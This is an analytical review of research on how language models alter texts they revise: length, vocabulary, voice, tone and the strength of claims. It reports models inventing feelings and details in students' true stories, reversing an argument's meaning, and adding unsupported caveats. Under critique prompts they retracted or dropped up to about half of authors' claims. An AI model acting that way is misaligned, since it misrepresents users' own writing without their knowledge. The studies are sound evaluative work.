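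Santagata and De Nobili found a similar tendency to add when they asked models to improve a soup recipe, but it weakened or disappeared when the ingredient list was long enough. With five ingredients, every reply from GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested only additions. With 50, the share of replies that suggested only additions fell to 27.5% for GPT-3.5 and 2.5% for Claude, and most of Claude's replies suggested both adding and removing ingredients.

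The news articles fit the hypothesis less well. A pull toward a preferred length should make texts more alike in length, but the standard deviation of article length only fell from 22.6% of the average before rewriting to 22.0% afterwards. With a b of 0.2, it would have fallen to about 18%. The published figures suggest a b of around 0.04, which is a very weak pull. The ban on omissions may have suppressed the pull, and the articles aren't a very sensitive test because most of them are between 400 and 600 words long.

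Huber and Niklaus themselves concluded that the models did not prefer texts of certain lengths. However, they were mainly interested in whether models leave long texts alone because they mistake length for quality, so they checked how changes in their various measures related to the original length. The preferred-length hypothesis is about length after revision, and their averages support it.

### Regression to the mean

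Long texts can shrink and short ones can grow even if nobody prefers a particular length. If two journalists independently write up the same hundred events, the first journalist's longest articles will be long partly because the events were complicated and partly because the writer happened to be wordy that day. The second journalist's articles on those events will tend to be closer to average length, because the second journalist doesn't share the first one's wordy days. Similarly, where the first journalist's articles were shortest, the second's will tend to be longer.

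This is regression to the mean, and it produces the same equation. If the two sets of log lengths have the same average and spread, and a correlation of r, the expected difference in log length between the second article and the first is −(1 − r) times the first article's distance from the average. With a correlation of 0.8, b is 0.2, as in the illustration above, and L∗ is the typical length of an article. A model that retells a draft from its gist is in much the same position as the second journalist.

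A pull toward a preferred length makes the revised texts more alike in length than the originals, unless something else adds new variation. Regression to the mean doesn't, because the revised lengths also vary by chance. Comparing the spread of lengths before and after revision can therefore help separate the two explanations, which a plot of change against original length can't do.

Averaging over whole collections also reduces the effect of chance, because one writer's wordiness and another's brevity mostly cancel out. In the CLEAR experiment, the longest group of texts was 8.6 times as long as the shortest before revision and 3.9 times as long afterwards. Chance variation between individual drafts can't explain much of that narrowing. It could explain more of the result if a study picked unusually long drafts from a single collection and reported that a model had shortened them.

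Good human editors would show the same pattern, because they shorten wordy drafts, as the teachers described earlier did with a model's longer comments. The pattern is therefore a bias only to the extent that it is stronger in a model's revisions than in skilled people's revisions of the same drafts.

### Differences in genre

The short and long texts in these studies were also different kinds of text. A Microtext makes a single brief argument, while an ArgRewrite essay has room for digressions. The model might have been responding to padding, which essays may contain more of.

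The model cut the third ArgRewrite drafts by 37% and the first drafts by 25%, even though the students had already improved the third drafts over two rounds of revision. Genre can't explain the difference, because the students and essays were the same. Unless the students added a lot of padding as they revised, it looks like an effect of length.

The passages listed by Huang and colleagues allow a similar comparison. Five of the collections come from Wikipedia.

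| Wikipedia collection | Average words before | Average words after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 53.1 | 54.0 | +1.7% |
| HotpotQA | 67.9 | 66.6 | −1.9% |
| Natural Questions | 86.9 | 81.0 | −6.8% |
| Climate-FEVER | 99.4 | 81.3 | −18.2% |
| FEVER | 113.4 | 91.1 | −19.7% |

Within this one source, the cut grew steadily with passage length, but this pattern didn't hold across sources. Passages from two scientific collections averaged 170 and 202 words, longer than any of the Wikipedia passages, but Llama 2 shortened them by less than 5%. It shortened passages about finance, which averaged 133 words, by 19%. Scientific abstracts may already be too dense to shorten easily, although the biomedical passages in another collection, TREC-COVID, shrank by 16%. Length and genre both seem to affect the size of the cut, but neither is enough to predict it.

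The length at which models switch from expanding text to shortening it also varies. The English Microtexts average about 75 words, and Llama 3.1 Nemotron expanded them by 40%, while Llama 2 slightly shortened Wikipedia passages of about that length. Any preferred length must therefore depend on the model, the request or the kind of text, and probably on all three. For example, a model might have learned roughly how long a good abstract or essay usually is.

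### The wording of the request

Prompt wording can change the average length of revisions. GPT-3.5 shortened far more summaries when the prompt described them as the model's own. *Same Change, Different Meaning*, a 2026 study of how rewriting alters claims, included a length target in its prompt, and the median rewrite was 99.1% of the original length. The 80 passages ranged from 47 to 262 words. Despite the target, 16 of the rewrites were more than 15% shorter or longer than the original, which put them outside the requested range.

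Comparing studies is risky because their prompts are worded differently, and a request to improve an argument invites changes that a request to restate the news doesn't. But the word "improve" may matter less than this suggests. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) asked three 2026 models either to improve or just to rewrite the same personal stories, and the style shifted in the same direction with both requests. The study measured 13 features but not the length of the whole text, so it is only indirect evidence about cutting.

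The wording of the instruction can't explain the pattern within the CLEAR experiment, because the model got the same instruction for every collection but lengthened one and shortened the others.

### Losing track of length

A model may also change a text's length without preferring shorter or longer text, because it can't accurately estimate how long the text is. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three small models write 1,000 summaries of government reports, with targets of between 100 and 400 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process). They then showed each model its own summaries and asked it to estimate their length. The errors were larger for longer summaries.

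Models were generally worse at controlling length when they were worse at estimating it. When asked for summaries of 100 to 400 words, Qwen3-8B missed the target by an average of 61 words and Llama 3.1 8B by 33. Llama estimated word counts better than token counts, and it also kept to limits better when they were stated in words.

These are absolute errors, so they don't show whether the summaries were too long or too short. If a model is as likely to overshoot as to undershoot, poor length tracking adds scatter to the length ratios but doesn't shift their average. It could explain a bias toward longer or shorter text only if the errors were mostly in one direction.

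There is a plausible way for them to acquire one. Someone who has only a vague idea of how long a text is will do best by adjusting their guess toward the length that such texts usually have. If a model does something equivalent and then writes to match its guess, it will make long texts shorter and short texts longer. The strength of the pull would be

b = e²/(e² + s²)

where e is the typical error in the model's sense of a text's log length, and s is the standard deviation of log length among texts of that kind. If e is half of s, then b is 0.2. On this account a preferred length is a by-product of uncertainty, and the pull should be strongest where the model's estimates are worst.

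This mechanism is speculative because Xiao and colleagues studied writing to a target length, not revision. A model revising a draft can keep roughly to the original length by working sentence by sentence, without counting. GPT-5.6 Terra's rewrites of 500-word articles stayed so close to the original length that poor length tracking can't be much of a handicap for a recent model, at least when the prompt tells it to keep all the content.

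Xiao and colleagues' remedy could be adapted to test the idea. They interrupted the models at the ends of sentences to insert a running word count, and Qwen3-8B's average miss fell from 61 words to 21. A researcher could give a model the draft's word count and a running count of its own revision, without asking it to match the two. If long texts then shrank less and short ones grew less, poor tracking of length would be part of the cause. If these changes stayed the same size, the model would be changing the length for some other reason.

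## What changes in wording, voice and meaning

A language model can replace many of a text's words without changing its length. These changes mostly go in one direction: vocabulary becomes more varied, adjectives become more common, pronouns and contractions become rarer, and hostile messages sound calmer. It is less clear whether the meaning also changes, because two of the main studies measured it with the same tool and reached opposite conclusions.

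### New words at the same length

Sung, Csuros and Sung (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM proofreading in L2 writing*, compared professional proofreaders with three models on 656 essays by college students learning English in ten parts of Asia. The models were GPT-4o and two small open ones, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B. The table gives the average change from the student's original.

| Proofreader | Total words | Different words | Adjectives modifying nouns, per 10,000 words |
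|---|---|---|---|
| Human | −1.0 | +0.6 | +18 |
| GPT-4o | +6.1 | +20.0 | +138 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.4 | +16.7 | +127 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | −15.1 | +16.8 | +205 |

Only DeepSeek changed the average essay length by a statistically significant amount. GPT-4o's versions were about six words longer than the originals but had 20 more distinct words, so a typical essay repeated words about 14 fewer times. All three models also chose rarer and less concrete words than the students had, while the human proofreaders did not significantly change the rarity or concreteness of the words.

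Some of these substitutions went beyond correcting errors. One student's "I often can smell" needed only a change of word order, but a model changed it to "I often catch a whiff", which suggests a fainter smell. Another student's "the social problem" became "a significant social problem".

However, the human proofreaders were told not to rewrite the essays, add content or reorganize them. The models' prompt used much the same wording about errors and intelligibility but left out that ban, so part of the difference may come from the instructions. Sung and colleagues also started with 192 measures of language and kept 15, partly by discarding those with no noticeable differences. The results are therefore better evidence of which features changed most than of how much the language changed overall.

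Short messages show the same separation between length and wording. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, gave four small open models thousands of tweets, online comments and other messages with the request "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." Human raters had already scored the originals for qualities such as toxicity (roughly, hostility) and politeness. The researchers trained a classifier to predict those scores from the original wording, then tested it on the polished messages. The last three columns of the table show how much of its accuracy remained. As a control, they translated each message into German and back.

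| Rewriter | Tokens changed | Median length ratio | Toxicity | Politeness | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 10% | 1.00 | 94% | 97% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13% | 1.00 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25% | 1.00 | 76% | 90% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 1.12 | 42% | 67% | 98% |
| Translation and back | 21% | 0.98 | 92% | 89% | 98% |

Qwen2.5-7B changed a quarter of the tokens without changing the median length, and it removed about a quarter of the information about how hostile the sender was. Translation, the control, changed nearly as many tokens but lost much less of that information, so the loss depends on which words a model changes as well as how many. The control is less helpful for politeness, because translation lost about as much information about it as Qwen2.5-7B did.

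Llama edited the most heavily, removing profanity from 82% of the messages that contained any and exclamation marks from 71%. In one comment, "some drunk moron will start another one soon" became "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". When Chen and Chen retrained the classifier on polished messages, it recovered only 39% of the accuracy it had lost on toxicity. Polishing had removed most of the information about toxicity, because messages that had differed in hostility now read almost the same.

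Whether this is a directional bias depends on what "polish" means. Someone who asks for help before sending an angry message may well want it to sound less angry, in which case deleting an insult is part of polishing it. But the prompt also required the models to keep the meaning, and a customer's fury may be much of what a complaint is meant to convey.

### Student essays and their human revisions

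The ArgRewrite essays are useful here because the students revised their own first drafts, so a model's revision can be compared with the writer's. The essays argue for or against self-driving cars and date from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the 86 first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. They used five kinds of request, each with and without the expert comments the students had received, for a total of 30 combinations of model, request and comments.

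The label "minimal" is misleading. The main text describes this request as asking for only necessary corrections, but the prompt in the appendix is "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." That limits the length but not how many words the model may change. The result therefore shows what happens when a model is told to rewrite a text at about the same length. Van Nuenen cites it, as do Chen and Chen, as evidence that models make large changes even when asked for small ones, but this prompt didn't ask for small changes.

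The researchers measured changes in vocabulary with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the relative frequency of each word in two texts and ignores word order. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 when the frequencies are identical to 1 when the texts have no words in common. If no word occurs twice within either text, it equals the share of words replaced, so changing "Visitors utilise the desks" to "Visitors use the desks" gives 0.25. Essays repeat words, so their scores don't generally equal that share.

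The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3 for vocabulary replaced. Given the expert's comments and the general request "Revise the essay", Claude Haiku averaged 0.476, and GPT-5 mini scored nearly three times as high as the students. With the same comments and the "minimal" request, Claude Haiku averaged 0.570, Gemini 0.576 and GPT-5 mini 0.616. Claude Haiku replaced more vocabulary under the "minimal" request than under the general one, probably because the "minimal" prompt used the word "rewrite" instead of "revise".

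The mix of word classes also shifted in a consistent direction.

| | Pronouns | Adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| Students' own revisions | Typically under 5% either way | Typically under 5% either way |
| Models, general request | −40% to −60% | +57% to +90% |
| Models, "minimal" request | −31% to −56% | +40% to +87% |

The models tended to remove phrases such as "I think" and "we all know", which students usually keep when they revise an essay. Much of the personal voice in these essays comes from those phrases and the anecdotes that go with them. The models' versions also scored higher on a measure of formal, analytical language.

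The models also used more emotional words, according to a dictionary that links words with particular feelings. In general revisions, positive words became 37% to 54% more frequent, words associated with trust 17% to 53%, and negative words 24% to 38%. The students' revisions typically changed each category by less than 5%. The models' shifts were larger when the researchers withheld the expert's comments, which suggests that specific criticism reduced these shifts somewhat.

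Part of this increase may occur because revisions delete other words. If a 100-word passage contains five emotional words and a revision only deletes ten pronouns and articles, the share of emotional words rises from 5% to 5.6%, an 11% increase, without any being added. This effect alone is too small to explain a 37% rise.

Abdulhai and colleagues don't tabulate length, but they print some essays in full. The following are rough word counts for GPT-5 mini's versions of two of these essays.

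| Version | First essay | Second essay |
|---|---|---|
| Student's first draft | 408 | 400 |
| "Minimal" revision | 318 | 378 |
| Grammar revision | 340 | 486 |

The "minimal" revision of the first essay cut 22% of its words, despite the instruction to keep a similar word count. The grammar revisions shortened one essay by a sixth and lengthened the other by a fifth. GPT-5 mini's general revision of the first essay had about 520 words, close to the 551 in the student's own second draft, whereas the Llama model tested by Huber and Niklaus shortened first drafts from this collection by a quarter on average. Two essays are too few to establish an average for GPT-5 mini, but they suggest that its effect on length was much less predictable than its effect on wording.

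### Personal stories

The students were writing arguments, which suit formal language. Personal stories are a harder test, because an informal voice is often part of what makes them effective. Van Nuenen used 300 stories, averaging 244 words, from sources that included transcribed oral histories, Reddit posts and written recollections. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each revised every story three times, once when asked to improve it, once when asked to rewrite it, and once when asked to improve it while keeping the author's voice. This produced 2,700 revisions.

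All 13 style markers moved in the same direction in all three models. The table shows nine of them, averaged across the models, for the plain request to improve the story.

| Marker | Change |
|---|---|
| Dashes | +326% |
| Commas | +67% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +53% |
| Emotion words | +14% |
| Word length | +8.5% |
| Sentence length | +7% |
| Function words (such as "the" and "of") | −8% |
| First-person pronouns | −9% |
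| Contractions | −31% |

The figure for dashes is so large partly because the originals had so few. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%.

To compare markers, van Nuenen used Cohen's *d*, which divides the average change by a standard deviation. Values above 0.8 conventionally count as large. The average size of *d* across the markers and models was 1.11 for "improve" and 1.16 for "rewrite", so the style shifted by almost the same amount without the word "improve".

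The result of 13 markers out of 13 is somewhat less impressive than it sounds, because five of them measure vocabulary and a revision that uses more varied words will tend to move several of these at once. The study also has no human revisions of the same stories, and a magazine editor working on a transcript of speech would add commas and remove repetitions too. The proofreading comparison and the ArgRewrite essays both suggest that people would change the style less, but those people were correcting errors or revising their own work, not polishing someone else's story.

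The models reached a similar style in different ways. GPT-5.4 and Gemini reduced the number of sentences by four or five per story, mainly by merging clauses, while Claude added nine. Counting only mergers and splits would have made Claude's habits look opposite to those of the other two.

The written recollections, which were already fairly formal, changed less than the Reddit posts. This suggests that models may have a preferred register and move each text toward it, much as they may have a preferred length. Contractions are a poor example of this pattern, though van Nuenen cites them as one. GPT-5.4 removed them from the oral histories and added a few to the recollections, but it also added them to the Reddit posts, which already had the most.

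### Asking a model to keep the writer's voice

Users can reduce this change of style by saying they don't want it. When the request mentioned "the author's voice and emotional tone", the average effect fell by 32%, from 1.11 to 0.76, though most markers still moved in the usual direction. The choice of model mattered more than the request. Even without the voice instruction, GPT-5.4 changed stories less (0.60) than Claude (0.93) or Gemini (0.97) did with it.

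The instruction to keep the voice shrank the effects on emotion words and word length by about 55%, but those on first-person pronouns and function words by only 10% to 15%. Van Nuenen tentatively suggests that such a request limits what a model adds more than what it removes. If so, a user could more easily stop a model from embellishing a story than from making the narrator less present.

The idea is plausible, but the study's other results only partly support it.

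| Effect of the voice request | Features that models usually increase | Features that models usually reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Shift shrinks by more than half | Emotion words, word length, abstract nouns | Contractions, clauses about actions and perceptions |
| Shift shrinks by a third or less | Phrases that look back on events | First-person pronouns, function words, words such as "because" |

If the suggestion were right, the top right and bottom left cells would be empty. The loss of contractions is one of the clearest cases of a model removing something, and the instruction almost completely stopped it.

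It is also hard to infer additions and removals from these measurements, because most of the markers are rates or averages. The rate of first-person pronouns can fall because a model deleted some or because it added other words. If a story grows by 9.4% and none of the new words is a first-person pronoun, the rate falls by 8.6%, which is the average fall in the study. Van Nuenen doesn't report the length of the revised stories, but Claude's probably grew, since it added nine sentences per story and the average sentence also got longer. Counting the pronouns that were deleted would separate the two explanations.

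The voice instruction sometimes led Claude to embellish more. One writer, describing how they messaged a stranger, said they loved keeping the people around them happy, "including strangers". Claude's version added "Something inside me shifted" and "Even strangers. Maybe especially strangers." The instruction also made Claude's revised stories more alike. Without it, 78% of 58 style features varied less between stories after revision than before, and with it, 95% did. Claude may have taken "voice" to mean a literary style and applied much the same style to every story.

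Chen and Chen tested a more explicit instruction that asked models to keep the writer's exact tone, including how angry, polite or sarcastic the message sounded. Qwen3-14B did so by changing only 2% of the tokens. Llama changed about as many as before (37%, against 36% with the ordinary request), but its median message was 35% longer than the original, up from 12%. It also kept more of the hostility, with 64% of the toxicity information surviving, up from 42%.

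Llama therefore added more and removed less, the opposite of what van Nuenen suggests. Llama is a much smaller model, and angry comments are very different from personal stories, so this result doesn't refute the suggestion for the three models in the original study. It does count against a general rule about how models respond to such requests.

### Measuring changes in meaning

Abdulhai et al. and van Nuenen both measured meaning with MiniLM, a small embedding model. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts about similar things get similar lists.

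Abdulhai and colleagues plotted the essays on a two-dimensional map of these embeddings. The students' revisions moved the essays short distances in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further, mostly in the same direction, and into an area of the map that contained no human essays. The researchers concluded that the models had changed the essays' meaning.

van Nuenen calculated the cosine similarity between each story and its revision, which is 1 when two embeddings point in exactly the same direction. GPT-5.4's revisions averaged 0.90, Claude's 0.85 and Gemini's 0.84, while random pairs of stories averaged only 0.22. The conclusion this time was that the revisions had changed the style and kept the content.

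The results themselves don't conflict. If embeddings are scaled to length 1, as is common, the distance between two of them is

distance = √(2(1 − cosine similarity))

A similarity of 0.84 is then a distance of 0.57, and a similarity of 0.22 is a distance of 1.25, so a typical Gemini revision was almost half as far from its original as a random other story was. In the ArgRewrite study, Gemini's shift under the "minimal" request without comments was 0.347. If that is a distance on the same scale, the similarity is 0.94, higher than any of van Nuenen's averages. The true similarity would be lower, because flattening embeddings onto a map shortens distances, but the shifts described as "large" in one study could easily be the same size as those described as having "preserved" meaning in the other.

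How faithful a revised story looks depends on what it is compared with. It is bound to look faithful next to an unrelated story, but it may look unfaithful next to a student's second draft, which reuses most of the first draft's sentences. Neither comparison measures how large a shift has to be before a reader would take the text to mean something else.

The ArgRewrite study claims that models alter meaning even when asked only to correct grammar, but these shifts were small when the models didn't also receive the expert's comments. On the MiniLM map, grammar requests without comments produced shifts of 0.039 for Gemini and 0.051 for GPT-5 mini, compared with 0.347 and 0.240 for the "minimal" request. On a second embedding model, the shifts for grammar requests were 0.012 and 0.013 without comments and about three times as large (0.033 and 0.042) with them. The comments covered claims, evidence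 and reasoning, so they contradicted the request to fix the grammar, and some of the change in content is what the expert asked for.

Embeddings also respond to wording, so a faithful paraphrase can look like a change of meaning. One student's first draft weighed up self-driving cars and concluded that the writer was wary of them and wouldn't buy one. In the second draft, the student kept most of the original sentences but firmly opposed making the cars popular, and added new arguments about lost jobs and inattentive passengers. GPT-5 mini's "minimal" revision reworded nearly every sentence but kept the main arguments and the wary ending. The student changed the essay's position more than the model did, but a measure that responds strongly to vocabulary could easily score the model's revision as the larger change.

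The opposite mistake is possible too. Another student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America wasn't ready for them. Claude Haiku, correcting the grammar, wrote "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, America is not ready". This reverses the comparison, so the reason no longer supports the conclusion. Only a few words changed, so measurements of the whole essay would barely reflect the reversal.

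A single similarity score combines several aspects of meaning. A classifier could still identify the topic of the polished messages almost as well as before, even where most of the information about hostility was gone. A similarity score that mainly reflected topic would have rated those messages as faithful, though a moderator looking for abuse would have disagreed.

### What examples and human judgement add

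Reading the essays reveals changes that a similarity score could not identify. The wary student's essay opens with friends of the writer's roommate crashing on a slippery road on their way to meet the writer. GPT-5 mini's general revision made the road icy and blamed the crash partly on impaired judgement and a lapse of attention, though the student had mentioned neither about these drivers. The "minimal" revision added "That accident has haunted me". When asked to expand the essay, the model wrote "I will never forget how ordinary that trip felt", as though the writer had been in the car.

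The model invented these facts and feelings in a true story, and the student would have to catch them before submitting it. The model also softened another essay. Its author had called self-driving cars "more of a hindrance to society than a help", but the "minimal" revision said that they "present serious trade-offs".

Abdulhai and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples show that such changes happen but not how often. The paper describes models as frequently changing a writer's conclusion, but it gives no count for the ArgRewrite essays.

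It does count opinions in a separate experiment, in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness and 55 of them could use GPT-4o mini. Another model classified essays by people who relied heavily on GPT-4o mini as neutral 68.9% more often than essays by people who had no access to it. But participants chose how much to use it, and those without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write. Much of the text was also new writing, which is a different task from revising a finished draft.

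Participants who used the language model heavily rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than participants without access did, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays. A satisfaction rating, such as a thumbs-up in a chat window, could therefore miss a loss of voice that the same person would report if asked directly.

People don't always notice when a model's style remains in their text. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited model-written text to match their own style. Their edits brought it closer to how they wrote unaided, but by statistical measures it was still closer to the model's style. They may have looked for well-known giveaways, such as em dashes or the word "delve", and missed the broader pattern. Or the measures may track something other than what people mean by their own style, in which case the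 participants weren't wrong.

A computer can easily detect an 8% fall in function words, but van Nuenen, who used no human readers, acknowledges that it is unclear which of the style shifts people would notice. The classifiers in the polishing study are also only stand-ins for readers.

Human judgement could settle more about changes in meaning. Readers who had each seen only one version of an essay could write down the author's position, the main reasons for it and how sure the author seemed, and the author could then mark what was wrong. Doing the same with the students' own second drafts would show how much of the change was ordinary revision. This comparison would also have to allow for students who changed their minds, as the wary student seems to have done.

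## How the wording of feedback changes the revision

A model may shorten a paragraph or more than double its length, depending on how the user words the request. In a 2026 study of scientific writing, three recent models cut paragraphs by 7% to 9% when the researchers asked only for polishing. When models had to list a paragraph's weaknesses and then address them, the paragraphs were two to three times their original length after three rounds, and OpenAI's models withdrew many of the authors' claims. The study didn't include a vague complaint such as "this isn't quite right".

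### Polishing a paragraph and defending it

In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 77 paragraphs, averaging 128 words, from 20 computer science papers that first appeared before ChatGPT's release, so no chatbot helped write them. Each paragraph compared the paper's work with earlier research, listed its contributions, analysed results or discussed what the results meant. Eight GPT versions and four models from other companies rewrote each paragraph. The prompt identified which part of the paper the paragraph came from but included nothing else from the paper. The default request was to revise the paragraph "so that it holds up under peer review".

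The researchers counted "ungrounded qualifications", their term for sentences that restrict or question a claim without any support in the material the model was working from. Such a sentence may say that the results don't establish something, raise a doubt absent from the original, or limit a claim to "the evaluated settings" without naming them. Repeating a limitation that the authors had already mentioned normally doesn't count. A separate model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, labelled the sentences without being told who had written them. In a test with planted sentences of known types, it caught 97% of the ungrounded qualifications and wrongly flagged 6% of the other sentences.

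The same model listed the 482 claims in the original paragraphs and judged what each rewrite did to them. A rewrite softens a claim by making it more tentative or limiting it to the tested settings. It retracts a claim by stating that the claim is false, unproven or true only in a narrower form. The table gives the results for eight of the twelve models.

| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, polishing | The same, revising for peer review | Claims softened, revising for peer review | Claims retracted, revising for peer review |
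|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' originals | 0.04 | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.02 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.02 | 0.31 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6-astra | 0.03 | 0.94 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.06 | 0.05 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 17% | 1.0% |

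When asked only to polish the paragraphs, all twelve models wrote ungrounded qualifications at close to the authors' own rate. When asked to make the paragraphs survive peer review, GPT-6-astra wrote one about every 106 words and retracted at least one claim in about 40% of the paragraphs that analysed results. Newer GPT versions generally qualified more than older ones. The versions from GPT-5.1 onwards also ran with high reasoning effort, which could account for some of the difference from GPT-4o, but not for the increase from GPT-5.6-sol to GPT-6-astra, because both used that setting.

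In another test, the models wrote new paragraphs from a list of a paper's methods and results, with a prompt that didn't mention peer review. GPT-6-astra again added the most ungrounded qualifications, with at least one in every discussion paragraph. The gaps between models were smaller than in rewriting, but the result suggests that GPT-6-astra is cautious whenever it interprets results.

### Nine ways to ask

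Liao and colleagues then varied the request but kept the paragraphs the same. They gave the first seven requests in the table below to six models, and later gave the last two to GPT-6-astra, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. All but the first two requests described the paragraph as part of a submission to a leading conference.

| Request | GPT-6-astra: softened | GPT-6-astra: retracted | Claude Opus 5.5: softened |
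|---|---|---|---|
| Polish it | 9% | 0.2% | 3% |
| Polish it, for an internal report | 7% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Polish it, for a conference submission | 11% | 0.0% | 7% |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% | 15% |
| Address a reviewer's likely concerns | 33% | 9.5% | 15% |
| Maximize the chances of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% | 12% |
| Make it hold up under harsh review | 33% | 5.8% | 14% |
| Make it scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% | not reported |
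| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% | not reported |

Mentioning a conference made little difference when the task was polishing. The six models softened 3% to 11% of the claims when asked to polish, and 14% to 33% under the three requests that mentioned peer review or a reviewer's concerns. They added the most ungrounded qualifications when the request named a reviewer's likely concerns, and even GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 added some.

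The request to maximize the chances of acceptance had a much weaker effect, although it also used the word "revise" and the stakes for the author were just as high. Replacing "polish" with "revise" and telling the model that the stakes are high therefore don't fully explain the increase, and expecting criticism seems to matter more.

Models also add ungrounded qualifications when the request doesn't mention a reviewer. GPT-6-astra produced 0.61 per 100 words when asked for scientific accuracy, compared with 0.77 in a rerun of the peer-review request. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 each added about as many under either request. Any request to check the claims seems to produce most of the effect, and mentioning a reviewer's concerns adds to it.

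The last request in the table, to state each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants, is the most informative about direction because it could mean strengthening understated claims as well as softening overstated ones. Compared with the peer review request, GPT-6-astra softened almost as many claims (31%) but retracted only half as many. To call this a directional bias, we would also need to know how many claims it strengthened. The labelling scheme had a category for strengthened claims, but the paper doesn't report their rate.

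The setup also favoured caution. The models couldn't see the rest of the paper, so they often couldn't tell whether a claim was true. Because they had to return only the revised paragraph, they could express a doubt only by changing the author's text. A human editor might instead leave the sentence alone and write "is this shown anywhere?" in the margin.

### Whether the caution was justified

Two doctoral students checked a sample of GPT-6-astra's changes against the full papers. The sample came from the rewrites that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns. It included all 46 claims that the labelling model had marked as retracted and 12 that it had marked as kept or softened. The students were not told which label each claim had received.

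Both students found that GPT-6-astra had changed 48 of the 58 claims. They agreed that 28 of these changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. The warranted changes included all 20 to claims that both considered overstated or contradicted by the paper, and the unnecessary ones included all four to claims that both considered well supported. The other cases were mainly explanations of why a result had occurred, which are harder to settle from the results alone.

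One warranted change involved the paper on ALTI, a method for working out which parts of an input influenced a model's output. The paper reported better results on datasets of short sentences and explained that those datasets were simpler. GPT-6-astra replied that the comparisons did not separate the effect of length from other differences between the datasets. The students agreed, because the paper never makes that separation. Another paper concluded that summaries in the journal eLife simplified their material more, and its readability scores confirmed this. GPT-6-astra still wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification", because it hadn't seen the scores.

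The students were stricter than the labelling model about what counts as a retraction. Both students labelled 18 of the 58 claims as retracted, and at least one did so for 28. By their standard, GPT-6-astra would have retracted roughly 4% to 6% of all the claims under this request, not 9.5%, assuming it retracted none outside the sample. Of the 18 retractions both recognized, they agreed that 13 were warranted and one was unnecessary. None of the 18 involved a claim that both considered well supported.

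The added qualifications did worse. The students read 60 of them, including 12 each by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and three were wrong. A redundant qualification isn't false but gives a careful reader no new information, often because the authors had already limited the claim.

So GPT-6-astra was usually right to withdraw a claim, but most of the caveats it added were unnecessary. We can't tell whether a person would have done better, because nobody asked the authors or an outside editor to revise the original paragraphs for review. A careful colleague with the same instructions might also have softened a third of the claims. But the difference between the GPT models and Claude Opus 5.5 shows that the request alone doesn't determine how much a reviser weakens the claims.

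### Criticizing the paragraph first

In the experiments above, the models had to imagine what a reviewer might object to. Liao and colleagues also had models write the objections. In each of three rounds, a model listed the paragraph's main weaknesses as a peer reviewer would, then revised the paragraph to address them. Each new round started from the latest revision. The models were not allowed to add new results, numbers, analyses or citations.

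When given the criticisms, GPT-5.5 retracted 11% of the claims in the first round and GPT-5.6-sol retracted 18%, although both had retracted almost none in the single rewrites. One paper originally said that "this network has better stability properties", and the revised paragraph said that the authors were making no such claim. Under the same conditions, Claude Opus 5.5 also added qualifications but retracted only 1.2% of the claims.

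The next table compares the first and third rounds, always against the authors' original paragraph. A dropped claim no longer appears at all.

| Model | Retracted: round 1 | Retracted: round 3 | Dropped: round 1 | Dropped: round 3 | Retracted or dropped: round 1 | Retracted or dropped: round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.8% | 10.2% | 7% | 27% | 18% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 18.3% | 19.1% | 9% | 30% | 27% | 49% |
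| GPT-6-astra | 25.3% | 17.4% | 8% | 30% | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.2% | 4.6% | 9% | 24% | 10% | 29% |

GPT-6-astra's retraction rate fell, but reversed retractions are unlikely to fully explain the fall, because the model also dropped claims from the text. By the third round, it had dropped or explicitly denied nearly half of the authors' claims, up from a third after the first. The researchers read 12 of the dropped claims. The model had replaced about a third of them with a disclaimer, and about half had disappeared when it turned the paragraph into definitions and statements of scope.

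The paragraphs lost claims, and with them much of the original argument, while growing to two to three times their original length (a log length ratio between about +0.7 and +1.1). A researcher who recorded only the word count would see the growth but miss the loss. The number of ungrounded qualifications per paragraph also rose for all four models, although GPT-6-astra's rate per 100 words fell slightly, from 1.87 to 1.67, because the paragraphs kept getting longer.

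Polishing the same paragraphs three times shortened them instead. The average fell from 128 words to 117 for GPT-5.6-sol, 114 for GPT-6-astra and 112 for Claude Opus 5.5, mostly in the first round, and almost no claims disappeared. Because the same models lengthened the paragraphs under another request, these results are hard to reconcile with a single preferred length for every kind of revision.

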